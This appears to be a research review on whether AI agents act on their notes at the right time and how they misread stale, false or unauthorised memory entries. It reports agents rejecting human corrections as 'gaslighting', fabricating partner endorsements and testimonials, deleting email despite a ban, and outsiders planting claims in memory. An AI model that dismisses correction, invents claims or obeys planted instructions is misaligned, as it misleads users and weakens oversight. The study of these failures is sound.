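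| Period | Tasks achieved by the group with pagers first | Tasks achieved by the group that waited |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before any pagers | 47% | 48% |
| Last two weeks of the first stage | 72%, with pagers | 49%, without pagers |
| Last two weeks of the second stage | 67%, after returning them | 74%, with pagers |

The waiting group barely changed until it received pagers, so the improvement probably wasn't due to natural recovery or to the attention people get in a trial. The first group kept most of its gains after returning the pagers. Weeks of prompts may have helped these people establish routines, although by then the waiting group had received pagers too, so there was no pager-free group for comparison. Even with pagers, people left more than a quarter of their tasks undone.

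Devices that mostly serve as records did less well in a trial with people who had mild to moderate dementia. Clarkson, Pitts and colleagues (2022), in *Dementia Early-Stage Cognitive Aids New Trial (DESCANT) of memory aids and guidance*, randomly assigned 468 people to usual care or to a package of memory aids with help from a trained practitioner. The package included a whiteboard, a calendar, sticky notes, a notepad and a clock that showed the day and date. After six months, the groups didn't differ significantly in how independently they managed daily life. The adjusted difference was 0.38 points on a 60-point scale, in favour of usual care.

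Prompts are not the only possible explanation for the contrast between these trials. Dementia gets worse over time, whereas the brain injuries in the NeuroPage trial were not progressive. Wilson and colleagues also counted the specific tasks people were reminded to do, while the dementia trial used a broad scale on which keeping a few extra appointments might hardly change the score. A much better test would give similar patients the same reminders, either on a pager or in a notebook.

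Other evidence suggests that using a record is itself a skill. *Memory rehabilitation* describes a 19-year-old with severe memory problems who had six months of intensive training with a notebook. The patient had to learn what each section was for, then how to write in it, and finally how to use the notebook in daily life. NeuroPage needs much less training because patients don't have to write the reminders or remember to look for them.

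Brain imaging may explain why a written record doesn't fully replace memory. Gilbert and colleagues describe an experiment in which people either remembered an intention or set a reminder for it. Reminders reduced the change in activity in a brain region that represents what the person intends to do, but not in a region that seems to track whether something needs doing. People who had stored the details elsewhere apparently still had to stay ready to act.

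A pager can take over some of that readiness, but only for an intention with a known time. It can't prompt someone to pass on a message when a colleague walks into the room. It will also go off at four o'clock with a reminder to phone the bank, even if the bank called back at three.

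## Do agents act on their notes at the right moment?

Agents often fail to act on information they can recall perfectly when asked. In tests from 2026, models missed the right moment more often in longer conversations, and when the user wanted something else at the same time. To-do lists and periodic prompts helped some models, but methods that made agents act more often usually also made them act when nothing was due. The best results came from software that tracks each intention separately and checks it before the agent acts.

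### Unprompted reminders

TriggerBench, by Zhang and colleagues, contains 1,265 tasks based on 488 scenarios. In each scenario, the user mentions something in passing without asking for a reminder. A developer might switch off a security check to test some code, or someone might say they mustn't spend more than $50 on a takeaway. After several turns on other subjects, a trigger message arrives that seems harmless but makes the earlier remark matter, such as an order for $80.

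The researchers checked that each task depended on memory. GPT-4.1 had to give the reminder when shown only the remark and the trigger, and had to fail when shown the trigger alone.

Every scenario also has an overloaded version, in which the trigger message ends with an unrelated request, such as one for a Thai restaurant. For 289 scenarios, there is another version in which the problem is already solved, so the model shouldn't bring it up. For example, the developer may have switched the security check back on. For 440 scenarios, the researchers also put a matching recall question, such as "Where did you put the laptop charger?", at the end of the same conversation.

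Zhang and colleagues inserted unrelated dialogue between the remark and the trigger to see how length affects reminders. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly at every length up to 100,000 tokens. But its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% with almost no inserted dialogue to under 40% at 100,000 tokens. The rate for a Qwen3 model that reasons at length before answering fell from 96% to 44%.

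The information was therefore still available, but the recall question had specified what to look for. Reminders based on users' own rules were an exception that supports this explanation. GPT-4o still gave about 90% of them at 100,000 tokens, probably because an order for an $80 takeaway resembles a rule about takeaways.

Demanding work before the trigger also made reminders less likely. When the Qwen3 model had to solve a competition maths problem first, it gave about 76% of reminders after 3,000 tokens of reasoning and about 40% after 50,000. An agent that has just spent an hour on a difficult bug may similarly be more likely to miss a reminder.

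### Rules in plain view

A model can neglect an instruction even in a very short prompt. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models writing tasks with a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters or ending with a certain phrase, and checked the answers with simple programs. The models followed the rule in 86% to 89% of answers, but in only 67% to 72% when the prompt also contained five arithmetic problems. Those prompts averaged about 400 tokens, so the rule was still in the models' context.

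Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer. When Mittal added a single arithmetic problem, DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate with a required closing phrase fell by 50 percentage points, while no model got worse at avoiding forbidden words. Each type of rule was tested with only six prompts, so the figures are rough. According to Mittal, this happens because a model has a chance to apply a ban with every word it writes, but the closing phrase is due only after hundreds of words about something else.

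On this account, a ban on deleting email should be fairly easy to follow, since it applies every time the agent issues a delete command. But the agent in the inbox experiment sometimes broke such a ban even after the user repeated it. This is probably because judging whether someone has given permission is harder than spotting a forbidden word.

Mittal also tried a more prominent format, with a heading that called the rule important and a closing reminder to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, but these prompts left out the original writing task, so the increase can't be attributed to the reminder alone. A separate experiment varied only the reminder, in prompts with up to five rules, and compliance rose by an average of 2 to 6 percentage points. In some combinations of rules and arithmetic problems, the reminder lowered compliance.

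### Why search misses the note

A memory system adds another way to fail, because it has to find the remark before the model can use it. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 either the whole conversation or text from one of four memory systems. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) here means a plain embedding search over past turns.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Plain trigger | Trigger with another request | Problem already solved | Overall |
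|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% | 60.0% |
| RAG | 68.9% | 27.9% | 62.6% | 51.6% |
| Mem0 | 71.3% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| A-MEM | 51.0% | 23.0% | 56.4% | 41.4% |
| Letta-style core memory | 75.2% | 53.9% | 54.7% | 62.3% |

The search-based systems did worse than giving the model the whole conversation, largely because the trigger and the earlier remark rarely share any wording. In scenarios about misplaced objects, deadlines and interrupted tasks, more than 94% of trigger-remark pairs have no content word in common. In one conversation about photography, the user mentions an anniversary toast at 4:45 p.m. and later asks what time it is while organising camera files. RAG, Mem0 and A-MEM all fetched turns about photography and missed the toast.

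An extra request made the search even less accurate, because the query was partly about something else. In the deadline scenarios, RAG retrieved the relevant remark 57% of the time when the trigger came alone and 15% of the time when it came with an extra request.

The Letta-style system, a simplified imitation of Letta's design, doesn't need to search for some facts. After each turn, a model can copy information into a core memory of up to 2,000 characters, which stays in the prompt. This core memory contained 93% of the deadlines in the plain scenarios, including the toast, so they were in GPT-4.1's prompt whatever the user was talking about.

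The Letta-style system's narrow lead over the whole conversation depends on TriggerBench's mix of tasks. About 77% of them call for a reminder, so the overall score favours systems that give more reminders. The Letta-style system gave more both when they were needed and when they weren't. If tasks that call for a reminder and tasks that don't counted equally, the whole conversation would score about 66% and the Letta-style system about 60%.

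*Memory That Looks Forward* (Groff, 2026) argues that such mismatches in wording are less common in natural speech. For the paper, a language model wrote 48 dialogues modelled on TriggerBench. Groff never reworded a dialogue because of its search results, but did make the search harder between batches by changing the instructions so that the remark and the trigger would share no names and the trigger would refer less directly to the remark. The remark ranked in the bottom half of earlier turns for similarity to the trigger in only 17% of the first batch and 29% of the second. Groff concludes that similarity is usually enough to find the remark.

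The search put the remark among its top five results only 55% of the time in the easier dialogues, and about 43% of the time across all dialogues, including the harder ones. A system that fetched five turns would therefore have missed the remark more often than not.

Groff's remedy is a list of open commitments. When a commitment's date or condition arrives, a program raises the similarity score of the linked note by 30%. This brought 95% of the hardest remarks into the top five, but Groff built the list from the correct answers instead of extracting it from the dialogue. A 30% increase is also too small to bring a very poor match to the top. In the earlier example of the update for Anna, it would raise the rule about board members from 0.27 to only 0.35, still far below the irrelevant note's 0.99. Groff therefore also tested a version that puts due commitments straight into the results.

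Another solution is to predict, when saving a note, what will later make it relevant. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProMemAgent*, tested this on timelines of 200 everyday events, in which someone might run out of oat milk and much later pass a grocery store. Ordinary similarity search found the right event for 99.5% of direct questions, but only 26% of the events that called for action when the current situation was the only query. Their system has a model describe future situations in which each event might matter, and also compares the current situation with those descriptions. This raised the share of events found to 81%. The method resembles an if-then plan, which also sets the occasion for acting in advance.

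### Asking for a reminder

A model that stays silent in TriggerBench may have connected the remark with the trigger but left it unmentioned because the user hadn't asked for a reminder. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding an explicit but general request to the original remark, such as asking for a heads-up if the user seems to forget. They worded the request to avoid hinting at the trigger.

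In short conversations about misplaced objects and similar changes, an explicit instruction raised GPT-4.1's score from 57% to 100%. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, it raised the score from 32% to 81%. The lack of an instruction therefore explains all of the failures in the short conversations, but not all of those in the long ones. When the trigger came with another request, the instruction raised the score from 25% to 60% in short conversations and from 13% to 41% in long ones.

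The scores with explicit requests matter most for an agent's notes, because a user who wants an agent to remember a rule will usually state it explicitly. Explicit wording helps a great deal, but when the conversation was long and the user was asking for something else, as often happens in real work, the agent in this test still missed more than half of the occasions to act on the request.

The explicit requests also made GPT-4.1 less likely to stay silent when something had already solved the problem. It correctly stayed silent 73% of the time with a request, compared with 82% without one.

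### Reminders that nobody needs

In the short conversations, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort gave the reminder on 98% of plain triggers and 92% of overloaded ones. But when the problem had already been dealt with, it stayed silent only 44% of the time. GPT-4o stayed silent in 83% of those cases, but it gave the reminder on only 63% of plain triggers and 22% of overloaded ones.

More reasoning made GPT-5.2 better at giving needed reminders, but no better at withholding them when the problem was already solved. With reasoning turned off, its score fell to 90% on plain triggers and 65% on overloaded ones, while its score on solved problems barely changed, at 43%. GPT-5.2 scored 83% overall on TriggerBench, only slightly more than the 77% an agent would get by always giving the relevant reminder, needed or not.

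Changing the prompt mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. On a sample of 260 tasks, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to intervene only when absolutely necessary. It then stayed silent on more solved problems (55%, up from 42%) but caught fewer overloaded triggers (57%, down from 92%). When they told GPT-4o to remind the user at the slightest hint of relevance, it caught more overloaded triggers (65%, up from 19%) but stayed silent on fewer solved problems (53%, down from 88%).

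### A simulated week

TriggerBench tests a single moment in each conversation, and the model only has to say something. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests agents over a simulated week of 80 steps, adapted from Virtual Week, a game psychologists use. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three everyday activities. It also selects any actions that are due from a menu that mixes real tasks with decoys. The menu helps the agent remember what there is to do, but the agent still has to work out when to do it.

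The week has 81 scored tasks, such as taking an antibiotic at breakfast or sending an email at 11:50. The agent hears about seven of them on one day and must do them on a later day. Eleven messages cancel, reschedule or otherwise change a task. The agent also has to look for some of the cues, because eleven channels, including a clock, an inbox and a library's list of reserved books, show nothing until the agent queries them.

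Liu and Gabriel score each run with Set-F1, which penalises both missed tasks and wrong actions. At every step, they compare the actions the agent chose with those that were due, and then add up the results for the week:

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP (true positives) is the number of due actions the agent took, FP (false positives) is the number of actions it took that weren't due, and FN (false negatives) is the number of due actions it missed. Suppose ten actions are due, and an agent takes eight of them and four wrong ones. Its score is

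(2 × 8) / (2 × 8 + 4 + 2) = 16 / 22 ≈ 0.73.

An agent that took only six of the ten actions but no wrong ones would score 12 / 16 = 0.75. The formula penalizes a missed action and a wrong one equally, which doesn't suit every task, since wrongly deleting an inbox is much worse than forgetting to tidy it.

Eight models each completed the week in several set-ups. The table gives their average Set-F1, the total number of wrong actions and queries, and the share of cross-day and changed tasks that the agents completed on time.

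| Set-up | Average Set-F1 | Wrong actions | Cross-day tasks | Changed tasks | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no aids | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% | 37.5% | 106 |
| To-do ledger | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% | 41.7% | 118 |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 130 |
| Heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 32.1% | 44.4% | 172 |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% | 47.2% | 203 |
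| Coordinator with three helper agents | 45.2% | 273 | 10.7% | 20.8% | 1,661 |

The 65.1% that the abstract attributes to a GPT-5.4 agent is the average of all eight models with an optional heartbeat. GPT-5.4 alone scored 79.1% in that set-up. Later work has used the lower figure as the score to beat. For example, *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) reports that a small model scoring 66.2% with its system surpasses the best published large-model set-up. That score is above the eight-model average, which includes several small models, but below GPT-5.4's 79.1%.

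### To-do ledgers

The to-do ledger is a short list of pending tasks that the agent rewrites at every step. Each task has a status and a time or cue. The ledger cut wrong actions by a third, from 199 to 134, and raised the average score by 2.8 points. Llama 3.3 70B gained 8 points and Mistral Small gained 11, but Mistral Large fell from 75.3% to 66.7% and GPT-5.3-Codex from 78.9% to 74.8%.

The ledger also lowered success on cross-day tasks, where a written list might be expected to help most. Success fell from 44.6% to 37.5%, but there were only seven such tasks, so the eight models together completed 21 instead of 25. The drop could be chance, but two features of the ledger could also have caused it. It held at most five items, and agents were prompted to keep the most urgent or likely ones, so a task for Thursday could easily be dropped on Tuesday. Agents were also prompted to identify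 tasks by their menu numbers, which PM-Bench reshuffled every day, so an entry kept overnight could point to the wrong action.

A ledger without these limits might do better, but the result shows how an agent can lose a distant commitment through the list meant to preserve it.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a periodic prompt from the scaffold for the agent to check whether anything is due. In PM-Bench, it arrives at fixed intervals and suggests channels worth checking, but doesn't reveal whether they contain anything. Agents seemed to need these prompts. Without heartbeats, they made about 13 queries each in the whole week and together completed only 4 of the 120 tasks that depended on a channel other than the clock.

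Automatic prompts ("heartbeats") every 30 minutes raised that number to 19, and success on tasks that required checking the clock rose from 46% to 60%. They also produced the highest success rate for changed tasks among the set-ups in the table. Overall performance still fell because the agents took many more wrong actions. Calculating back from the published scores gives about 36 more correct actions and 290 more wrong ones across the eight models.

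The heartbeats probably lowered scores overall because they weren't timed to the tasks. Most arrived when nothing was due, and a prompt to check for tasks may also have encouraged agents to pick something from the menu. Heartbeats at both 30 and 60 minutes did worse than no heartbeat, whether Liu and Gabriel averaged the models' scores or pooled all the actions. The 30-minute version did slightly better than the 60-minute one on the average, but slightly worse on the pooled actions. The effect varied by model. Heartbeats every 30 minutes lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 43% to 30% but raised Qwen3-32B's from 51% to 58%.

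Agents did better when they could decide whether to turn the heartbeat on, but nearly three quarters of the average gain came from Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Each model completed the week only once in each set-up. Without Qwen3-8B, the average would be 64.1% with the optional heartbeat, 65.0% with the ledger and 62.6% with neither, so the evidence for the ledger is about as strong as the evidence for the optional heartbeat.

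More checking isn't enough either. In the team set-up, three helper agents suggested which channels to query and which tasks might be due, and a coordinator made the final choice. The team made almost 16 times as many queries as the single agent, but its score was much lower. When Liu and Gabriel replayed the same evidence with the helpers voting on each action, the score fell to 37% with a majority vote and 35% with a unanimous one. The agents had more of the information they needed, but they couldn't reliably use it to choose the right action.

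### Tracking each intention

Bei and colleagues tried to improve that last step with PRO-MEMORY, which records each pending intention and the messages that support it. At each step, a model looks at the intentions that may be affected and decides whether to act, wait or query a channel for a missing fact. It can also judge that an intention has been fulfilled or withdrawn. The software removes a one-off intention once the agent has acted on it, so that the agent won't repeat the action.

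One PM-Bench task is to call an insurance desk at a set time, but a later message cancels the call. A-MEM fetched related notes and proposed the call too early, then proposed it again after the cancellation. PRO-MEMORY waited, removed the intention when the cancellation arrived, and did nothing at the set time.

Across five models, the average PM-Bench score was 47.9% without a memory system, 56.4% with similarity search and 73.2% with PRO-MEMORY. Unlike the automatic heartbeats, PRO-MEMORY reduced both kinds of error. With GPT-4o, it raised the number of tasks done on time from 32 to 48 and cut wrong actions from 19 to 5.

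PRO-MEMORY's lead over the best alternative is much smaller. RWM, in which a second agent decides when to remind the first, averaged 69.5% and beat PRO-MEMORY on GLM-4.7. For some models, PRO-MEMORY also received feedback from the evaluator after each simulated day, while the alternatives did not. In repeated runs with three models and no feedback, PRO-MEMORY beat the best alternative by an average of only 1.9 points.

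It is also unclear how much the stored intentions contribute. When Bei and colleagues made the system discard all pending intentions at each new event, its score fell by only about 2 points on two Claude models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, replacing the messages linked to each intention with the most recent messages lowered the score by over 8 points and more than doubled the rate of wrong actions. This suggests that checking the right evidence before acting matters more than keeping a list of intentions, at least when a week's history is short enough for the model to reread.

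Zhao and Wu's system, which stores each intention with a trigger, an action and a status, raised DeepSeek-Chat's score from 67.7% to 82.9%. In their tests, the model did worse with every retrieval-based memory than with no store. Bei and colleagues, however, found that similarity search helped all five of their models on PM-Bench. The studies used different models and implementations, so it's hard to say why these results differ. In both, tracking whether an intention was due helped much more than fetching related notes.

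### Would newer models do better?

The leading models in these tests, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have all been superseded. Bei and colleagues' PM-Bench results date from November 2026, but they also come from older models. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the absolute scores probably understate what the best agents can now do.

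Improvement may be uneven, however. Xu and colleagues tested several models on everyday timelines, giving each model the full history. GPT-5.4 provided 77% of the needed help, compared with 49% for GPT-4.1, but it intervened in 24% of the cases where no help was needed, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1. Their own system, which used a much smaller model, provided 67% of the needed help and intervened in only 4% of the cases where none was needed. They had trained that model on similar timelines, including many in which the right response was to do nothing.

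## How do agents misread their own notes?

Agents tend to act on notes without considering how they came to be written. In tests from 2026, models relied on notes that were false, out of date, missing a condition or based on something the user had never said, sometimes even when the correct information was in the same context. Labels that show a note's source and software that retires outdated facts prevented many of these errors, but both can cause new ones.

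### What a note leaves out

A person who reads an old note often remembers something about writing it, such as being unsure or in a hurry. An agent in a new session has only the text, so it can't tell a checked fact from a guess worded the same way unless the scaffold has saved a date, a source or a degree of confidence. Even with such memories, people usually accepted a word that researchers had secretly added to their lists.

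Agents in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several companies share a group chat and work towards common goals, can lose track of their doubts as they write and summarise notes. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that after every 40 actions an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and that it summarises the file when it gets too long. One of the agents, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote: "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." But a conclusion such as "I checked the document thoroughly" can survive in the file without any record of what remained uncertain. The agent can compare that conclusion with its action log during the session, but after several summaries it has only the conclusion.

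### False when written

In one incident in the Village, agents hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When people told them it didn't exist, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting. Their logs recorded the search and their discussions about whether the document was real, but these records weren't evidence that it existed. An agent later wrote a history of the Village, praising the group for trusting its collective experience over official statements. Anyone relying on that history would wrongly conclude that the document existed and that the agents were right to reject the correction.

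Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar problem in an agent that played Pokémon. Gemini became fixated on tea, an item that the player has to bring to a thirsty guard in remakes of the game but that doesn't exist in the original. The report also describes "context poisoning", in which false information about the game gets into the agent's goals and summaries. The agent could then pursue an impossible goal for a long time, because the text it relied on to correct itself contained the error.

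In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents running a simulated vending machine often did worse over time, although each task was simple. Bad notes may not have caused the decline, since an agent can misjudge its business for other reasons.

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) measured how persistent false notes can be, using logs from Reflexion, the system in which an agent writes an account of each failure for its next attempt. In 16 simulated household tasks, the agent kept writing nearly the same account, and none of the 121 accounts named the object the task was about. One task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of the agent's notes were about a tomato and a microwave. The agent received the correct task description at the start of every attempt.

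The software reported only that the agent had failed, so the agent had to guess why. When the researchers wiped its notes before each attempt, it solved two of the tasks on the first try. Those tasks had previously taken it seven and eight attempts. It still couldn't solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so the notes weren't its only problem. These logs came from GPT-3.5, a very old model. GPT-4o-mini always named the right object, but it also solved only two of the tasks.

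Other false notes come from faulty scoring. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites research in which an automatic evaluator's errors led to false memories, and in which models added safeguards against failures that had never happened.

False claims can also persist as a model repeatedly rewrites its memory, which *KEEPER* (2026) calls "self-consistency bias". Deleting the original note may not remove the error, according to *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026). The note influenced the agent's actions while it was in use, and the agent may have written further notes about the results.

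### True once, now outdated

A note can go out of date without anyone contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. An agent that plans the user's commute should stop suggesting the bike, even though the user never said they were cycling less.

Chao and colleagues created 400 such scenarios and placed each scenario's two remarks in a conversation of up to 150,000 tokens. They asked the models three questions about each scenario. One asked directly whether the old fact still held, another took the old fact for granted, and the last asked for help that depended on the current situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 55.2% overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%.

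In scenarios where the newer remark changed the same fact, such as where the user lived, Gemini recognised the change 92% of the time when asked directly. When a question assumed the old fact was still true, Gemini pointed out the error only 30% of the time.

Some scenarios also require a doubtful inference. In one, a user who has settled into life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, after dry heat drove it indoors. The agent is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be travelling. Asking whether the user had moved would be sensible, so the scores may make models look somewhat worse than they are.

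Most memory systems didn't help. Zep, which did well on explicitly updated facts in the comparison of twelve systems, scored only 6.0% here. The same underlying model scored 8.7% when it read a shortened version of the conversation. Zep can mark an old fact as invalid when a new one contradicts it, but news of a broken leg doesn't contradict an old note about cycling. LightMem did better, at 17.8%, but it rarely revised old notes. Even when it retrieved the relevant old entry while saving a new remark, it flagged the entry for updating only 3.3% of the time.

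An agent can also retrieve the current fact and not use it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory search returned the correct, latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

Notes can also contain conclusions drawn from facts that have since been corrected. An agent that knows a user lives in Seattle might save a separate note about which airport to use, and correcting the address wouldn't change that note. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), correcting only the original fact gave 90.7% accuracy on later questions. Removing the outdated conclusion as well raised it to 99.6%.

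### When outdated notes are worse than none

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm outdated notes can do. In each run, a simulated agent worked through 160 tasks, choosing a tool for each. At some point a different tool became the right one, and the task description didn't reveal the change.

During this reversal, an agent that kept all its notes active succeeded 21.0% of the time, while an agent with no memory succeeded 30.9% of the time. TEPA, the researchers' own system, retires notes that later results contradict and succeeded 95.0% of the time. A version of the test with real files and tools gave almost the same results.

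The agent in these tests was a fixed program, not a language model, so the experiment shows what happens if an agent keeps following outdated notes, but not how often a language model would follow them.

The researchers also give a condition under which memory does more harm than good:

*p* × *f* > *b*

Here *p* is the probability that the search returns an outdated note, *f* is the probability that the agent follows it, and *b* is the benefit from notes that are still correct. Suppose the search returns an outdated note 60% of the time and the agent follows it half the time. The outdated notes then cause errors in 30% of tasks. If the correct notes raise the success rate by only 20 percentage points, the agent would do better without any memory. (These figures are invented.)

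In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested small language models from the Qwen3 family. In one scenario, the model had to choose a meeting room. A current calendar entry in its context gave Room B, while an old note gave Room A. The three larger models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, almost always followed the calendar.

The researchers then made the old note more convincing, mainly by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. In the most misleading version, the largest model followed the note every time, and the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) followed it 63% of the time. The larger models were better at reading dates, which may be why a wrong date misled them more.

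### Missing its conditions

A correct lesson can become misleading when an agent forgets where it applies. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved without notes. The model wrote lessons from them and revised these after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only a little over half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

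The fall from 100% looks especially large because the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model had solved. They also tested 33 puzzles that it could solve at least once in ten attempts. On these, its average success rate still fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of revision.

The model often combined lessons from different kinds of puzzle, and its revisions removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. In a simulated online shop, for instance, one saved procedure led an agent to keep clicking "Next" even when the right product was on the page and it should have clicked "Buy Now". Removing this one procedure raised the agent's success rate.

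More capable models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues let several of them manage their own notes over 400 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, peaked at 80% with them and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so its notes still helped at the end, but less than before.

An agent can also treat a coincidental detail in its notes as a condition for applying a rule. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory linked doubling a number with the word "Tuesday". On a later problem, it doubled the result and answered 122, even though it recognised that the correct answer was 61.

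### An observation taken for an instruction

Some notes accurately record what someone said but omit who said it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, studied this with 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it directly, while in the other it came from a source that couldn't authorise the agent to act on it, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. A model then turned each history into notes.

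Across seven models and seven sets of instructions for writing notes, the models turned 17.8% of the unauthorised claims into notes that implied too much authority. For example, they might record the assistant's suggestion as the user's decision, or an observation as a standing rule. They saved another 8.2% of the claims with their limits intact and left out the rest. The rate of false authority ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5's rate was low largely because it saved few of these claims.

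When the researchers gave agents notes that stated the claims without any source, the agents acted on 50.3% of the unauthorised claims and 49.4% of the authorised ones. The notes were the same for both kinds of claim, so the agents had no way to tell them apart.

Notes that omit the source of a claim could easily undermine a ban on deleting email. The sender of an email might claim that the user has approved the deletion. If the agent saves this as "deletion approved", it won't be able to tell later whether the approval came from the user or the sender.

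### Someone else's claim

Agents that work together also copy one another's errors into their notes. The main example in Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* comes from a Village project to reduce poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool that checked whether people were eligible for benefits, and several Claude agents emailed charities about it. Heifer International declined in two replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool.

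Opus 4.1 had received one of the rejections itself and interpreted it correctly, but its memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim. The scaffold included this file in every prompt. In later emails, Opus wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

The note probably wasn't the only cause, because the same agents also invented users and testimonials for a puzzle game they promoted, with no misleading claim to start from. Still, the case shows that a false entry in a memory file can mislead an agent even when the file also contains correct information.

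Outsiders can exploit the same weakness by placing a claim where an agent is likely to save it. If the agent's note doesn't record the claim's provenance (where it came from), the agent may treat the claim as something it learned from the user.

### What the remedies gained

The table compares results with and without each remedy. The tests differ too much for the gains to be ranked.

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it |
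|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and sources on entries | Accuracy of four small models (Hu and Ramachandran) | 37–49% | 72–95% |
| Labels for what a note may authorise | Unauthorised actions (Zhan and colleagues) | 16.9% | 0% |
| Retiring facts that new remarks undermine | Overall score on STALE (Chao and colleagues) | 8.7% | 68.0% |
| Retiring facts that new entries replace | Correct answers about changed facts (the TEPA study) | 58.3% | 89.0% |
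| Keeping original records instead of rewritten lessons | Puzzles solved (Zhang and colleagues) | 43.2% | 76.6% |
| Taking the cause of failure from the log | Notes that name the right object (Dixit and colleagues) | 0% | 86% |

### Dates and labels

Explicit labels were much better at keeping agents from acting on unauthorised claims than mentioning the source in a sentence. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, agents still acted on 40.5% of these claims when the notes described their sources in prose. A separate label showing what each note could authorise reduced this to 5.8%, and combining the label with the prose description reduced it to 2.7%.

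Agents given the labels still carried out about 54% of the authorised actions, so the labels didn't simply make them more cautious. A general warning that memory might be unreliable did, cutting both authorised and unauthorised actions to about 26%.

The researchers then tested the whole process from writing notes to acting on them. A model identified the message each note came from, and software labelled the note according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 out of 350 to none, while authorised actions stayed at about 40%. This is a strong result, but a label based on who said something can't show whether it is still true.

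Dates help with that, but only if they are accurate. Wrong dates misled the larger models more than anything else in the room-booking test. A note's date should show when the agent learned the fact. If a scaffold uses the date of the agent's last rewrite instead, a fact from March can look as though the agent learned it today. Hu and Ramachandran also told the models to prefer the newest authoritative source, but this had little effect. Removing the outdated item worked best, with 95% to 100% accuracy.

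### Retiring old notes

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar benefit from removing obsolete facts, though its size depended on the model. With contexts of equal size, Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly without the obsolete facts and 33 with them. Qwen3 answered all 74 without them and 65 with them.

In the system that Chao and colleagues built, a model decides which facts are obsolete by checking each new remark against older notes that it might affect. It can keep a note, mark it as outdated, replace it or mark the current situation as unknown. The last option suits the cyclist, whose broken leg rules out biking to work but doesn't show how they will get there instead.

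Most of this system's gain came from questions that asked directly about an outdated fact or assumed it was still true. The system was still weak at using the current situation to help the user, scoring 32% and 43% on the two types of scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55% on the same questions by reading the whole conversation, but it is also a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, which ran the memory system.

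With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, TEPA gained about 31 percentage points, no more than keeping only the latest value for each fact did. It correctly answered only 4% of questions that required several linked facts. In a separate test with changed user preferences, its most elaborate version did no better overall than no memory.

TEPA decides when to retire a note partly by counting. It estimates the note's reliability as

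(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2),

where *s* is the number of observations that support the note and *f* is the number that contradict it. It retires the note if the result falls below 0.3. A note with eight supporting observations would need 21 contradictions, so TEPA also has a faster rule that looks only at recent results.

This method suits facts about which tool works, but not instructions. A user can lift a ban on deleting email by saying so once, and the agent shouldn't wait for more evidence. If the agent deletes ten emails and nobody complains, that isn't evidence that the ban has ended.

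Deleting notes also risks losing facts that are still true. In *StaleBench* (2026), a model answered 98% of questions correctly when GLM-4.6 decided which entries to change or delete. When a smaller model decided, accuracy fell to about 81% because the smaller model deleted valid facts. A safer design moves old notes to an archive, as TEPA does, so a person can restore them.

Keeping the original records gives similar protection against bad rewriting. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 solved 76.6% of puzzles with the original records, 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, and 43.2% with constant rewriting.

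### Checking before acting

An agent could avoid many of these errors by checking a note against the present situation. The room-booking test suggests that this can work, since most of the models ignored a plain, outdated note when a current calendar entry was available. But the researchers put the calendar entry in the prompt. In actual use, an agent would first have to decide to check the note, and an outdated note contains no sign that it needs checking.

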